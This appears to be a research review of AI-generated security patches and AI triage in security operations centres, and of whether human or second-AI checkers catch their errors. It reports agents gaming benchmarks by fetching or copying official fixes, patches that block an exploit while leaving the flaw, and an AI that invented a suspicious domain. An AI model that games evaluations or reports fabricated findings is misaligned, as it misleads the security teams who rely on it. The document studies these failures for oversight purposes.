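The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches and recorded what was wrong with each. Some patches had more than one fault, so the counts add up to 155:

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke other behaviour | 55 | The patch added a correct check but also made the function exit early and skip later steps. |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 | The patch enlarged a block of memory and left the wrong calculation that overran it. |
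| Check too weak or incomplete | 28 | The patch limited how much memory a file could claim, but the limit still allowed huge amounts. |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | In the network analyser Wireshark, the patch trusted a packet length that the attacker chooses. |
| Wrong kind of defence | 15 | In the logging library Log4j, the patch restricted a dangerous lookup feature that it should have switched off. |
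| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect. |

The most common fault, losing some of the program's existing behaviour, is often the least dangerous for security, because many patches with this fault did fix the vulnerability. They still cause harm when the lost behaviour matters, and a company whose program starts failing after a security update may hesitate to install the next one. A patch that treats the symptom or checks too little leaves an attacker a way in after the team has stopped looking for one.

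The wrong patches were concentrated on certain flaws. Of the 63 flaws, 29 had no wrong patches from any of the ten combinations. If the wrong patches had been spread evenly at random, only about five flaws would have had none. The other 34 had more than four wrong patches each on average. Several agents therefore tend to fail on some of the same flaws, although Team Atlanta got somewhat better results by having an AI choose among different agents' patches.

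### Other languages and newer models

Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap by running AI-generated patches against the tests that developers add when they fix a flaw. Their study, described in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), covered 112 security bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Patches from the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' tests in about 61%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

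For one bug in the programming language PHP, the developers corrected the faulty logic, whereas a typical AI-style patch returned an error whenever the input looked unusual. The AI-style patch stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, and only the new test that came with the developers' fix revealed the difference. A team with a newly reported flaw does not yet have such a test.

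A patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw still blocks attackers who have only the known exploit. The Northwestern researchers called such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it leads the team to believe the problem is solved, but that goes too far. Whether the patch does more harm than good depends on what the team would have done without it and how long the remaining flaw stays open.

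The study also found that benchmark scores can be misleading. One agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four steps, and another copied a related fix from the project's history. The benchmark also counted a correct fix as a failure because a test the agent had written clashed with the developers' test file. Telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

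*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in November, all more recent than those in the studies above, on 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The researchers planted new flaws in real projects and told the agents what the software was for and what threats it faced, but not what the flaws were or where to find them. To succeed, a patch had to block the researchers' exploits and keep the program's functions working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts, and three other models came within three percentage points of it.

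This result is better than the top score on PatchBench, even though the agents had to find the flaws themselves. However, the tasks were different and relied on exploits that the researchers had written, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the models improved. Both results suggest that a strong agent can still fail on a third or more of difficult repairs.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once when given four attempts at each. A security team could reach that figure only if it could identify a correct patch among the four. On 66 of the tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so a team that picked a patch at random would sometimes have picked a bad one.

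AI-generated patches have also become very cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% of attempts at about $0.04 each, compared with $1.85 for Claude Opus 5.5. At these prices, paying an engineer to check a patch costs far more than generating it.

### Why patches need more checking than alerts

In the studies by Team Atlanta and by Shen and colleagues, between a fifth and more than half of the AI-generated patches that stopped the PoC were wrong, depending on the agent and the flaws. The AI's "harmless" verdicts in the example SOC were much more reliable, at 99.96% correct.

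By the earlier rule for when a check is worth the time, AI-generated patches therefore justify longer checks. In the earlier example, checking an AI that was wrong 2% of the time was worth 10 minutes. If a fifth of the patches are wrong and the other figures stay the same, checking one is worth 100 minutes. A reviewer who merges a patch because the PoC no longer causes a crash can't easily justify that decision by the time it saves.

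Part of checking a patch needs little human effort. On 38% of PatchBench tasks, Codex produced a patch that stopped the PoC but was wrong, and the related attacks alone exposed about two fifths of these patches. Those attacks came from about twenty minutes of automatic fuzzing per flaw. The researchers used their reference fix to discard a few unsuitable inputs, but a team could do most of this without one. The remaining wrong patches had changed the program's behaviour, and somebody has to know what the program is supposed to do to find them.

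### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published much less encouraging results. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six had become public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

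Each model worked on each flaw in three ways: in a single attempt, with repeated feedback from an automatic check, or freely. The researchers combined these with nine prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the fix, as a real bug report might. Running every combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

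1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. One vulnerability in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let user input reach a component that runs whatever code it receives. Both models often filtered certain characters out of the input when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. An attacker might find an input that the filter does not cover.

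In September, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) objected that some prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden them to test their work, and that the researchers had used only the default reasoning settings. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises these objections. The firm also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied, but accepted that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

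Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome because it works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which writes AI-assisted patches for open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised two of those patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the people who wrote the 1Password paper had also come from Trail of Bits, as had Hussain. These ties don't make the objections wrong.

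The objection about testing is serious, because the Northwestern study found that instructions for building and testing made a 20-point difference on C and C++ bugs. The objection about misleading prompts explains less, since restricting 1Password's own results to correct guidance raises the share of clean fixes only from 26% to 31%. Misleading prompts are also a fair test of what happens when a hurried engineer passes on a mistaken bug report, although they don't show what the tools can do at their best. The 86% figure comes from a subset of the patches, but the gap between it and 26% reflects the familiar difference between stopping an exploit and repairing a flaw.

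Other critics attacked the grading, in which the two models assessed their own and each other's patches. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post on Davi Ottenheimer's security blog flyingpenguin, notes that by the paper's own account these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The official fix for the Linux flaw, which the graders treated as correct, contained a small error that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders flagged it in only 24 of them. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the problem to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

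flyingpenguin presents these mistakes as proof that the study is false. However, they made the AI's patches look better than they were, so correcting them would push the 26% down. The objections from Trail of Bits suggest that the tools could have done better under fairer conditions, which would push it up. Nobody has rerun the study with both problems repaired.

The two sources give different fix rates for correct guidance. flyingpenguin reports 65.0% from the paper, while the other source reports 31%. Both report about 15% for wrong guidance. It is unclear why the rates for correct guidance differ, but they may count different prompts or different outcomes. The difference matters because a rate of 65% would mean that poor information caused most of the failures, while 31% would mean that the models usually failed even with good information.

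The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show that engineers would have done better. The paper did examine two human fixes, the one for Linux and one for the web server freenginx, and both were defective, according to flyingpenguin. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate that the first official patch for a hard flaw is often imperfect too.

Hussain criticised the paper's scholarship. The paper claimed there was very little earlier work on the subject, did not cite AutoPatchBench, and used the term "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues. These faults are good reasons to read the paper with care, but they do not show what the right percentage would be.

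### The October revision and what survives

1Password revised its post on 26 October. The company's research page had presented the study under the heading "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review", but the revised title is about the quality of the information models receive. 1Password now explains near the top of the post that the 26% includes prompts with wrong information, and concedes that the study's constraints may have limited what the tools could do. The main percentages did not change.

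The stated hypothesis differs between the paper and the revised post. In the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time. In the revised post, the hypothesis is a success rate above 67%, which is close to the opposite. This doesn't affect the data, but it leaves little reason to trust the claim that the results were surprisingly bad.

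The 26% figure comes from a test with six hard flaws, instructions that were sometimes wrong, and graders that often disagreed with people, so a security team should not expect the same rate for its own patches. Many everyday flaws can be fixed by changing only a few neighbouring lines, and Wheeler considers AI especially good at those once somebody has told it what to fix.

The finding that a patch can stop the exploit without fixing the flaw still holds. Shen and colleagues, Team Atlanta and the Northwestern researchers all reached it on different flaws and with better grading methods. Wrong guidance probably does harm too, since the fix rate fell by half or more on either version of the figures. The AI relies too heavily on the engineer's report, and a reviewer who wrote that report is poorly placed to notice when this happens.

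Mierczuk and colleagues also argue that an engineer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written the patch. They did not measure this, but it is plausible for flaws like the one in mruby, where most of the work is tracing a crash in the virtual machine back to the compiler. An AI patch for such a flaw may save little time if the reviewer checks it properly, and most of the apparent saving may come from skipping that check.

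Supervised patches in real projects seem to do considerably better than 1Password's. Trail of Bits reviewed all 130-plus patches that its engineers had written for Patch the Planet and the projects' maintainers had accepted. It confirmed that 21 of its changes had broken something that worked before, at most about one for every six patches, and that none had broken a security protection. But an AI agent searched for these defects and may have missed some. The review also counted only new defects, so it would not have caught a patch that left part of the original flaw open.

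## Do analysts and code reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Security teams rely on people to catch the AI's wrong verdicts and faulty patches. Most studies have measured whether AI makes these people faster or more accurate overall, and few have recorded what they do when the AI is wrong. In the most detailed field study, analysts often downgraded the AI's assessment when it overstated a threat. They never overturned a verdict of "harmless", either because those verdicts were all correct or because nobody noticed the wrong ones.

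### Do people make better decisions with AI?

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave the same six tasks to two groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven worked without an LLM, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The tasks covered topics from a professional certification exam, such as recognising phishing emails, ranking passwords by strength and matching defences to threats.

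The students with LLMs did better than those who worked alone on most of the easy and medium tasks. The widest gap was on a legitimate email, which 88% of the students with LLMs recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the others. Results on the hard tasks were mixed. Students with LLMs often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies of data) as a defence against attacks on previously unknown flaws, although it offers little protection against them. On another question, where the right answer was to share information about threats, several of them chose a different defence.

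Pekaric and colleagues suspect that fluent but wrong answers misled these students. However, the study did not include answers from an LLM alone, so it is unclear whether the students followed bad advice or misapplied good advice. Some students also answered harder questions without consulting the LLM, which looks more like disuse than over-reliance, and they tended to give vaguer answers.

The paper also suggests that LLMs help resilient people most, but the study is best treated as a pilot. Students rated their ability to recover from stress in a short questionnaire, and these resilience scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.86 among students with LLMs and 0.49 among those without. With so few students, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Resilience scores in the LLM group also hardly varied, so that group's correlation depends on differences of a point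 or two on a 24-point range. The paper describes no random assignment, and the students without LLMs were more than four years older on average.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a much larger test. The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either by hand or with Dropzone AI's product. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned failed logins that suggested somebody was trying stolen passwords.

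The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported that analysts with the AI were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second. Dropzone supported the project and announced the results jointly with the alliance, which says the company had no influence on the content.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the AI and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative improvements of 13% and 5%. The two accounts may define accuracy differently, but neither explains the gap. If the percentages are shares of analysts who reached the right conclusion, and the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the difference on the second alert.

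Neither account reports whether the AI was ever wrong in the two scenarios. If it was right both times, an analyst who copied its answer without reading it would have been scored as fast and accurate, and the 15% of aided analysts who got the second alert wrong must have rejected or misread a correct answer. If the AI was sometimes wrong, some of that 15% may have followed its mistake. The published figures don't show which of these opposite problems occurred.

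The study also covered only escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so it did not test whether people notice an attack when the AI has closed the alert.

A more believable benefit is that AI helps analysts stay thorough as they tire, because software can carry out steps they would otherwise skip. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% between the first and second alerts among analysts working by hand and by 16% among those using AI. But a complete report does not show that the analyst checked it. The participants may also have been unusually willing to use AI, since they rated AI in security at 8.3 out of 10 before they started.

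### Which verdicts do analysts overturn?

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts working on real alerts. Two doctoral students joined a university's SOC as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI system called the Companion. It searched the logs and other sources, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst had to close every ticket.

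The researchers offered the Companion to experienced colleagues for the last four months and compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Measuring reliance by copied text would therefore overestimate how often they accepted the AI's judgement.

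The counts in the paper imply this breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts. They rated the alert less serious in 34 cases and more serious in two. They did not overturn any of the 38 "benign" verdicts, and they never added an action the Companion had not recommended.

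This could mean that the Companion's "benign" verdicts were all correct, which is quite possible because most alerts are harmless, or that the analysts had stopped looking for attacks it missed. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even if a second investigation had confirmed all 38 verdicts, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 8%.

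Many of the corrections drew on knowledge that the AI did not have. In 15 of the 26 cases where analysts changed "uncertain" to "benign", the alert concerned a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set these up. Their judgement was reasonable, but it might also have helped an attacker who used such a tunnel on the same network.

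Of the seven "malicious" verdicts that analysts changed to "benign", one was a clear mistake by the AI. The alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer. The other six were matters of judgement, such as how seriously to take suspicious traffic from a reputable cloud provider when the firewall had already blocked it.

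In another ticket, the Companion listed a suspicious domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft indicated that the domain was invented, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts remained vigilant, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how many invented details went unnoticed. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets, although they could also check its evidence without messaging it.

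The analysts most wanted evidence they could see. They barely used the Companion in its first month, and one insisted on repeating its searches by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use rose afterwards, and analysts ran nearly half of the SOC's tickets through it in the last four weeks. A screenshot shows that a search took place and what it returned, which would expose some fabrications, but not whether the AI searched in the right place. The case of the physicians who gave in to wrong answers with supporting citations suggests that genuine evidence can make a wrong conclusion more persuasive.

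Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but this depends on the analysts' own guesses about how long the work took by hand. One analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one without the Companion, and took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with it. The recorded times include interruptions, so they may overstate how long the work took.

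The analysts in the study were probably more careful than usual because managers had picked experienced staff to reduce the risk of missed errors, use of the Companion was voluntary, and it was not an official tool. Still, one analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust could change if a SOC formally approved such a system.

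*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution among security staff at a multinational company. Two researchers spent six months with the staff and built LLM tools with them. The 18 participants treated the AI's output as provisional and considered whether it was easy to inspect, consistent and worth the effort of checking. The study did not test how accurate their judgements were.

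Hahn and colleagues also collected some less reassuring comments. A new recruit began investigations with the AI's account of the root cause, and another analyst said that the tool "helps with things I don't know". The AI is useful in these situations, but they are also where a person is least able to recognise its mistakes.

An experiment by Kramer and colleagues, which both field studies describe, came closer to testing whether people fix an AI's mistakes. It involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that an LLM wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the LLM, the summaries were more readable and consistent and took less effort. Neither field study reports whether the analysts restored the missing details, which would matter more to the next person who investigates the incident.

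### What SOC staff worry about

The 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed were worried about missed attacks, whereas earlier research on security operations centers had focused on the burden of false alarms. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance the highest of five LLM risks. The researchers had chosen and defined these risks, which may have made over-reliance more prominent than it would have been in an open conversation. Still, a few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify the AI's output, and people have little reason to invent such an admission.

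A SOC manager predicted that people would skip one review because the tool works and skipping is easier, then another, until the AI is making more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". This closely matches the "learned carelessness" that Parasuraman and Manzey described, but the manager had not observed it happening. Participants also blamed time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. Fatigue, burnout and overload are already common in SOCs, according to earlier studies cited by Thurner and colleagues, including Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review *Humans and automation*.

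Most of the practitioners wanted AI to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final decision to people. That makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted investigation, but only up to a point. In the example SOC, the AI already flagged about 27 harmless alerts for every attack. If it flagged many more, analysts would probably spend less time on each one and start dismissing real attacks themselves.

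The practitioners disagreed about whether AI should respond to attacks automatically. One analyst thought this was too risky, but another argued that delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs said the number of alerts made automation essential, and one was already using an LLM application for alerts about logins from distant places.

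They may all be right about different actions. If *p* is the chance that an alert is a real attack, acting without waiting for a person pays when

*p* × loss from waiting > (1 − *p*) × cost of acting wrongly

Suppose that waiting for an analyst during a real attack does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work. If wrongly locking an account loses one hour, locking it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If wrongly disconnecting a critical server loses 1,000 hours, disconnecting it is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 91%. A SOC could therefore sensibly let the AI lock accounts but not disconnect critical servers. But this calculation requires a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack, and the AI's stated confidence may not be reliable.

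Reddit posts show similar caution. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums and found that people mostly described using LLMs to support their own decisions. Posters rarely described letting an LLM handle a threat from start to finish, and they complained about unreliable answers and the effort of checking them. The researchers could not verify who had written the posts.

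Records of use are consistent with this, at least for chatbots. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial in which 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Most of the questions concerned routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text. A mistake in such an answer can still mislead an investigation, but the analysts reached the verdict themselves. Some products close alerts without an analyst's verdict, so the habits of chatbot users are a poor guide to how people will supervise those products.

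The interviews and Reddit posts are good evidence that security staff worry about over-reliance, but they do not show how many attacks staff have missed because of it.

### Where code reviewers look

One experiment recorded what code reviewers did with an AI's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. They recruited 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience and wrote 72 reviews in total.

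Each developer received up to three programs, each under a different condition: no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers wrote the last kind of review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI, to simulate a perfect reviewing tool.

Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported. Those given either kind of AI review mostly commented on the places the review mentioned, while developers without one varied much more in where they commented. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more minor problems than those who worked alone, but not a greater number of serious ones.

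The 89% does not by itself show automation bias, because many of the reported problems may have been real. Looking where the AI points is also sensible if its review is complete. But the developers behaved similarly with ChatGPT's review and with the perfect one, and they had no easy way to tell which one they had been given. A developer who receives a list of small problems may reasonably think someone has already searched the code for large ones.

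ChatGPT's review did not significantly reduce the number of serious problems that developers found either. The experiment therefore shows that AI reviews influence where developers look, but not that this caused anyone to miss a serious problem. With 24 reviews in each condition, a moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

The developers also seem to have checked what they accepted. Even with the perfect review, they took as long as they did without one, because they had to understand each comment and compare it with the code. This suggests that a better reviewing tool won't save a careful reviewer much time, since the saving would come mainly from checking less.

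When a team relies on two reviewers, it is a particular problem if both look at the same parts of the code. Suppose each has a 50% chance of examining the line that contains a flaw. If they choose where to look independently, at least one will examine it 75% of the time. If both follow the same AI review, that chance may be only 50%, because either both examine the line or neither does.

Students who used an LLM in the experiment by Pekaric and colleagues also gave similar advice. Of these students, 90% recommended password managers and 90% recommended a second step at login, such as a code sent to a phone. This is good advice, and the unaided students gave it far less often. But some unaided students suggested measures that the LLM group did not, such as logging in with a fingerprint. When two analysts have consulted the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

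Tufano and colleagues tested an old model on small programs, and most of the faults were problems such as duplicated code rather than security flaws. Their result still suggests a risk in using AI reviews to check patches. In the mruby case, an AI agent added a check to the virtual machine when the mistake was in the compiler. An AI review that discussed the new check in detail could keep the human reviewer's attention on the virtual machine instead of the compiler.

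Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined pull requests (proposed code changes) in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review, so reviewers had no chance to catch mistakes in them before merging. By early 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people.

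Much of the review that looks like growing care was not independent. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

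For security patches, it makes more sense to count the developer who suggested the vulnerability's cause to the agent as the author. A developer who was wrong about the cause is unlikely to notice the same mistake in the patch.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Both findings may be true, since more changes can receive some review while each review becomes less thorough, much as the SOC manager feared. Neither study was about security patches in particular, and the number of comments is a rough measure of care because better patches need fewer comments.

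### Does AI make people overconfident?

The best-known warning about confidence comes from Perry and colleagues, who found that people using Codex wrote less secure code and felt more confident in it. This is dangerous because people who are sure of their code have little reason to check it. However, Sandoval and colleagues tested an assistant from the same period and found only a small effect on security. People with AI help introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than people without it. Schreiber and Tippe's summary incorrectly suggests that Sandoval and colleagues found an improvement.

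Later studies of other tasks found no rise in confidence. Reviewers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues were about as confident with an AI review as without one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's test, both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review took this to mean that the AI had improved results without over-reliance.

That conclusion does not follow. The analysts working by hand were already so confident that the others had little room to score higher on the scale. Analysts can also feel unsure and still skip a check. Most importantly, average confidence combines people who were right with people who were wrong. A useful test would compare analysts' confidence in the wrong answers they accept from the AI with their confidence in the mistakes they make alone.

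The results may also differ from those of Perry and colleagues because the tasks were different. People who write code with an assistant may come to see the code as their own, whereas a reviewer's job is to find fault with someone else's work. If so, an engineer who asks an AI for a patch is at greater risk of overconfidence than the colleague who reviews it.

### Are novices or experts more exposed?

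The practitioners interviewed thought that junior analysts trusted AI more. Many considered LLMs most useful for junior staff, but some argued that only experts can reliably spot the models' mistakes.

The mammogram experiment partly supports them, since wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than very experienced ones. None of the security studies above made the same comparison. The Companion's users were all experienced by the standards of a SOC staffed largely by students, and Pekaric and colleagues tested only students. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited people with varying experience, but its announcement does not compare results by experience level.

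The code reviewers averaged 11 years of experience and still concentrated on the places the AI mentioned. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that experience may not help people notice what the AI left out, even if it helps them reject a wrong comment.

The number of AI mistakes a reviewer lets through depends both on how easily the AI misleads them and on how many mistakes reach them. For example, a junior analyst might review 200 simple verdicts a week, of which 1% are wrong, and accept three quarters of the wrong ones, letting through 1.5 errors a week. A senior colleague might review 20 full investigations a week, of which 20% contain a serious error, and accept a quarter of the faulty ones, letting through one error a week. The senior analyst would catch a much larger share of the mistakes but still let through two-thirds as many as the junior analyst, and mistakes in a full investigation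 are likely to do more harm.

Novices are therefore probably easier to mislead, while experts may face the more damaging mistakes. This balance could change over time, because if AI handles most routine alerts, junior staff may get too little practice to become the experts who are supposed to check it. One analyst expected a generation that could not work without LLMs, and compared this to the decline of map reading. But some of the same SOCs used LLMs to train new staff, so AI could either weaken or strengthen analysts' skills.

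Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether analysts catch an LLM's mistakes. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while the researchers varied its reasoning, citations and stated confidence. The experiment would be most informative if the LLM sometimes dismissed a real attack, because practitioners fear that mistake most and existing studies provide the least evidence about it.

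### An experiment worth running on patches

None of the studies above asked professional reviewers to judge realistic AI-generated security patches with known defects. Such an experiment could use the patches from Team Atlanta and PatchBench, which include many that stop the proof of concept but are wrong, as well as correct patches for similar flaws.

In a study, each reviewer might receive 12 patches, four of them wrong, which is a realistic share. All 12 would compile, pass the project's tests and block the proof-of-concept exploit. The reviewer would have the original bug report and the usual tools, and would decide whether to merge each patch. The researchers should not reveal how many are wrong, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

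Random assignment to three versions would separate possible causes of error:

| Version | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| A | The patch and the AI's explanation, labelled as the work of an AI |
| B | The patch alone, labelled as the work of an AI |
| C | The patch and the same explanation, labelled as the work of a colleague |

If reviewers merged more wrong patches in version A than in version B, the explanation would be misleading them. If they merged more in version A than in version C, they would be deferring to AI in particular. If all three groups did equally badly, the problem would be that the patches are hard to judge, and training people to distrust AI would achieve little.

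The researchers would also have to count the correct patches that reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every defect. They should record how long each decision took and how confident the reviewer was. To find out whether AI patches save work, they would need a fourth group, in which engineers wrote their own patches for the same flaws.

To distinguish reliably between catching 50% and 70% of the wrong patches, the experiment would need about 93 judgements of wrong patches for each version. If each reviewer judged four wrong patches, that would take about 24 reviewers per version, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Three versions would need at least 72 professionals for perhaps a day each. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited more people than that, though properly reviewing 12 patches would take much longer than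 investigating two alerts.

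## Can a second AI do the checking?

AI review is cheap enough that a team could run a second model over every closed alert and every patch. The second checker adds protection only where it catches what the first one misses, so its value depends on how far the two make the same mistakes. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set this out for a radiologist and a computer aid that look for tumours on the same X-ray. If one checker misses a share p₁ of the flaws and the other misses p₂, then

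chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of their misses

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the two tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard. It equals the correlation between the misses multiplied by √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)). For two checkers that each miss 20%, that square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points to the 4% that both would miss by chance:

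| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The formula covers misses only. A team that acts whenever either checker objects also has to deal with both checkers' false alarms.

### Why separate checkers miss the same flaws

Two checkers that work separately can still miss many of the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 50 obvious flaws that nobody misses and 50 subtle ones that each checker misses 40% of the time. Each checker then misses 20% of all the flaws. Both miss 16% of the subtle ones, or 8 of the 100 flaws, which is twice the 4 expected if their misses were independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software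 fault detection techniques*, proved that repeating one method of checking never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever flaws differ in difficulty. Running the same model twice with the same prompt is this kind of repetition.

Different models' errors also overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A verdict on an alert often has only one wrong option, so the 60% figure does not apply directly.

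*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations, which fit the formula better. They ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, two checkers that each miss 20% of problems would both miss the same 16%, hardly better than one checker alone. But the questions were not about security and GPT-4o is now old, so the correlation for alerts or patches could be quite different.

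*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, which could cancel some of the benefit of using better models. If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% of flaws get past both. If their successors each miss only 10% but the correlation rises to 0.7, 7.3% get past both.

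A second AI's review is less useful when both AIs tend to make the same mistakes, but it still helps. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking the majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had read. A patching agent and its reviewer have a similar problem if both start from the same mistaken bug report.

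### When the second AI trusts a tool's notes

In practice, the second checker often sees the first one's output, which can raise the second checker's miss rate. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, measured this effect with 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. The researchers built a code analyser that writes notes on each risky operation, listing which checks protect it and which are missing. They then asked language models whether each function was vulnerable, varying only the notes.

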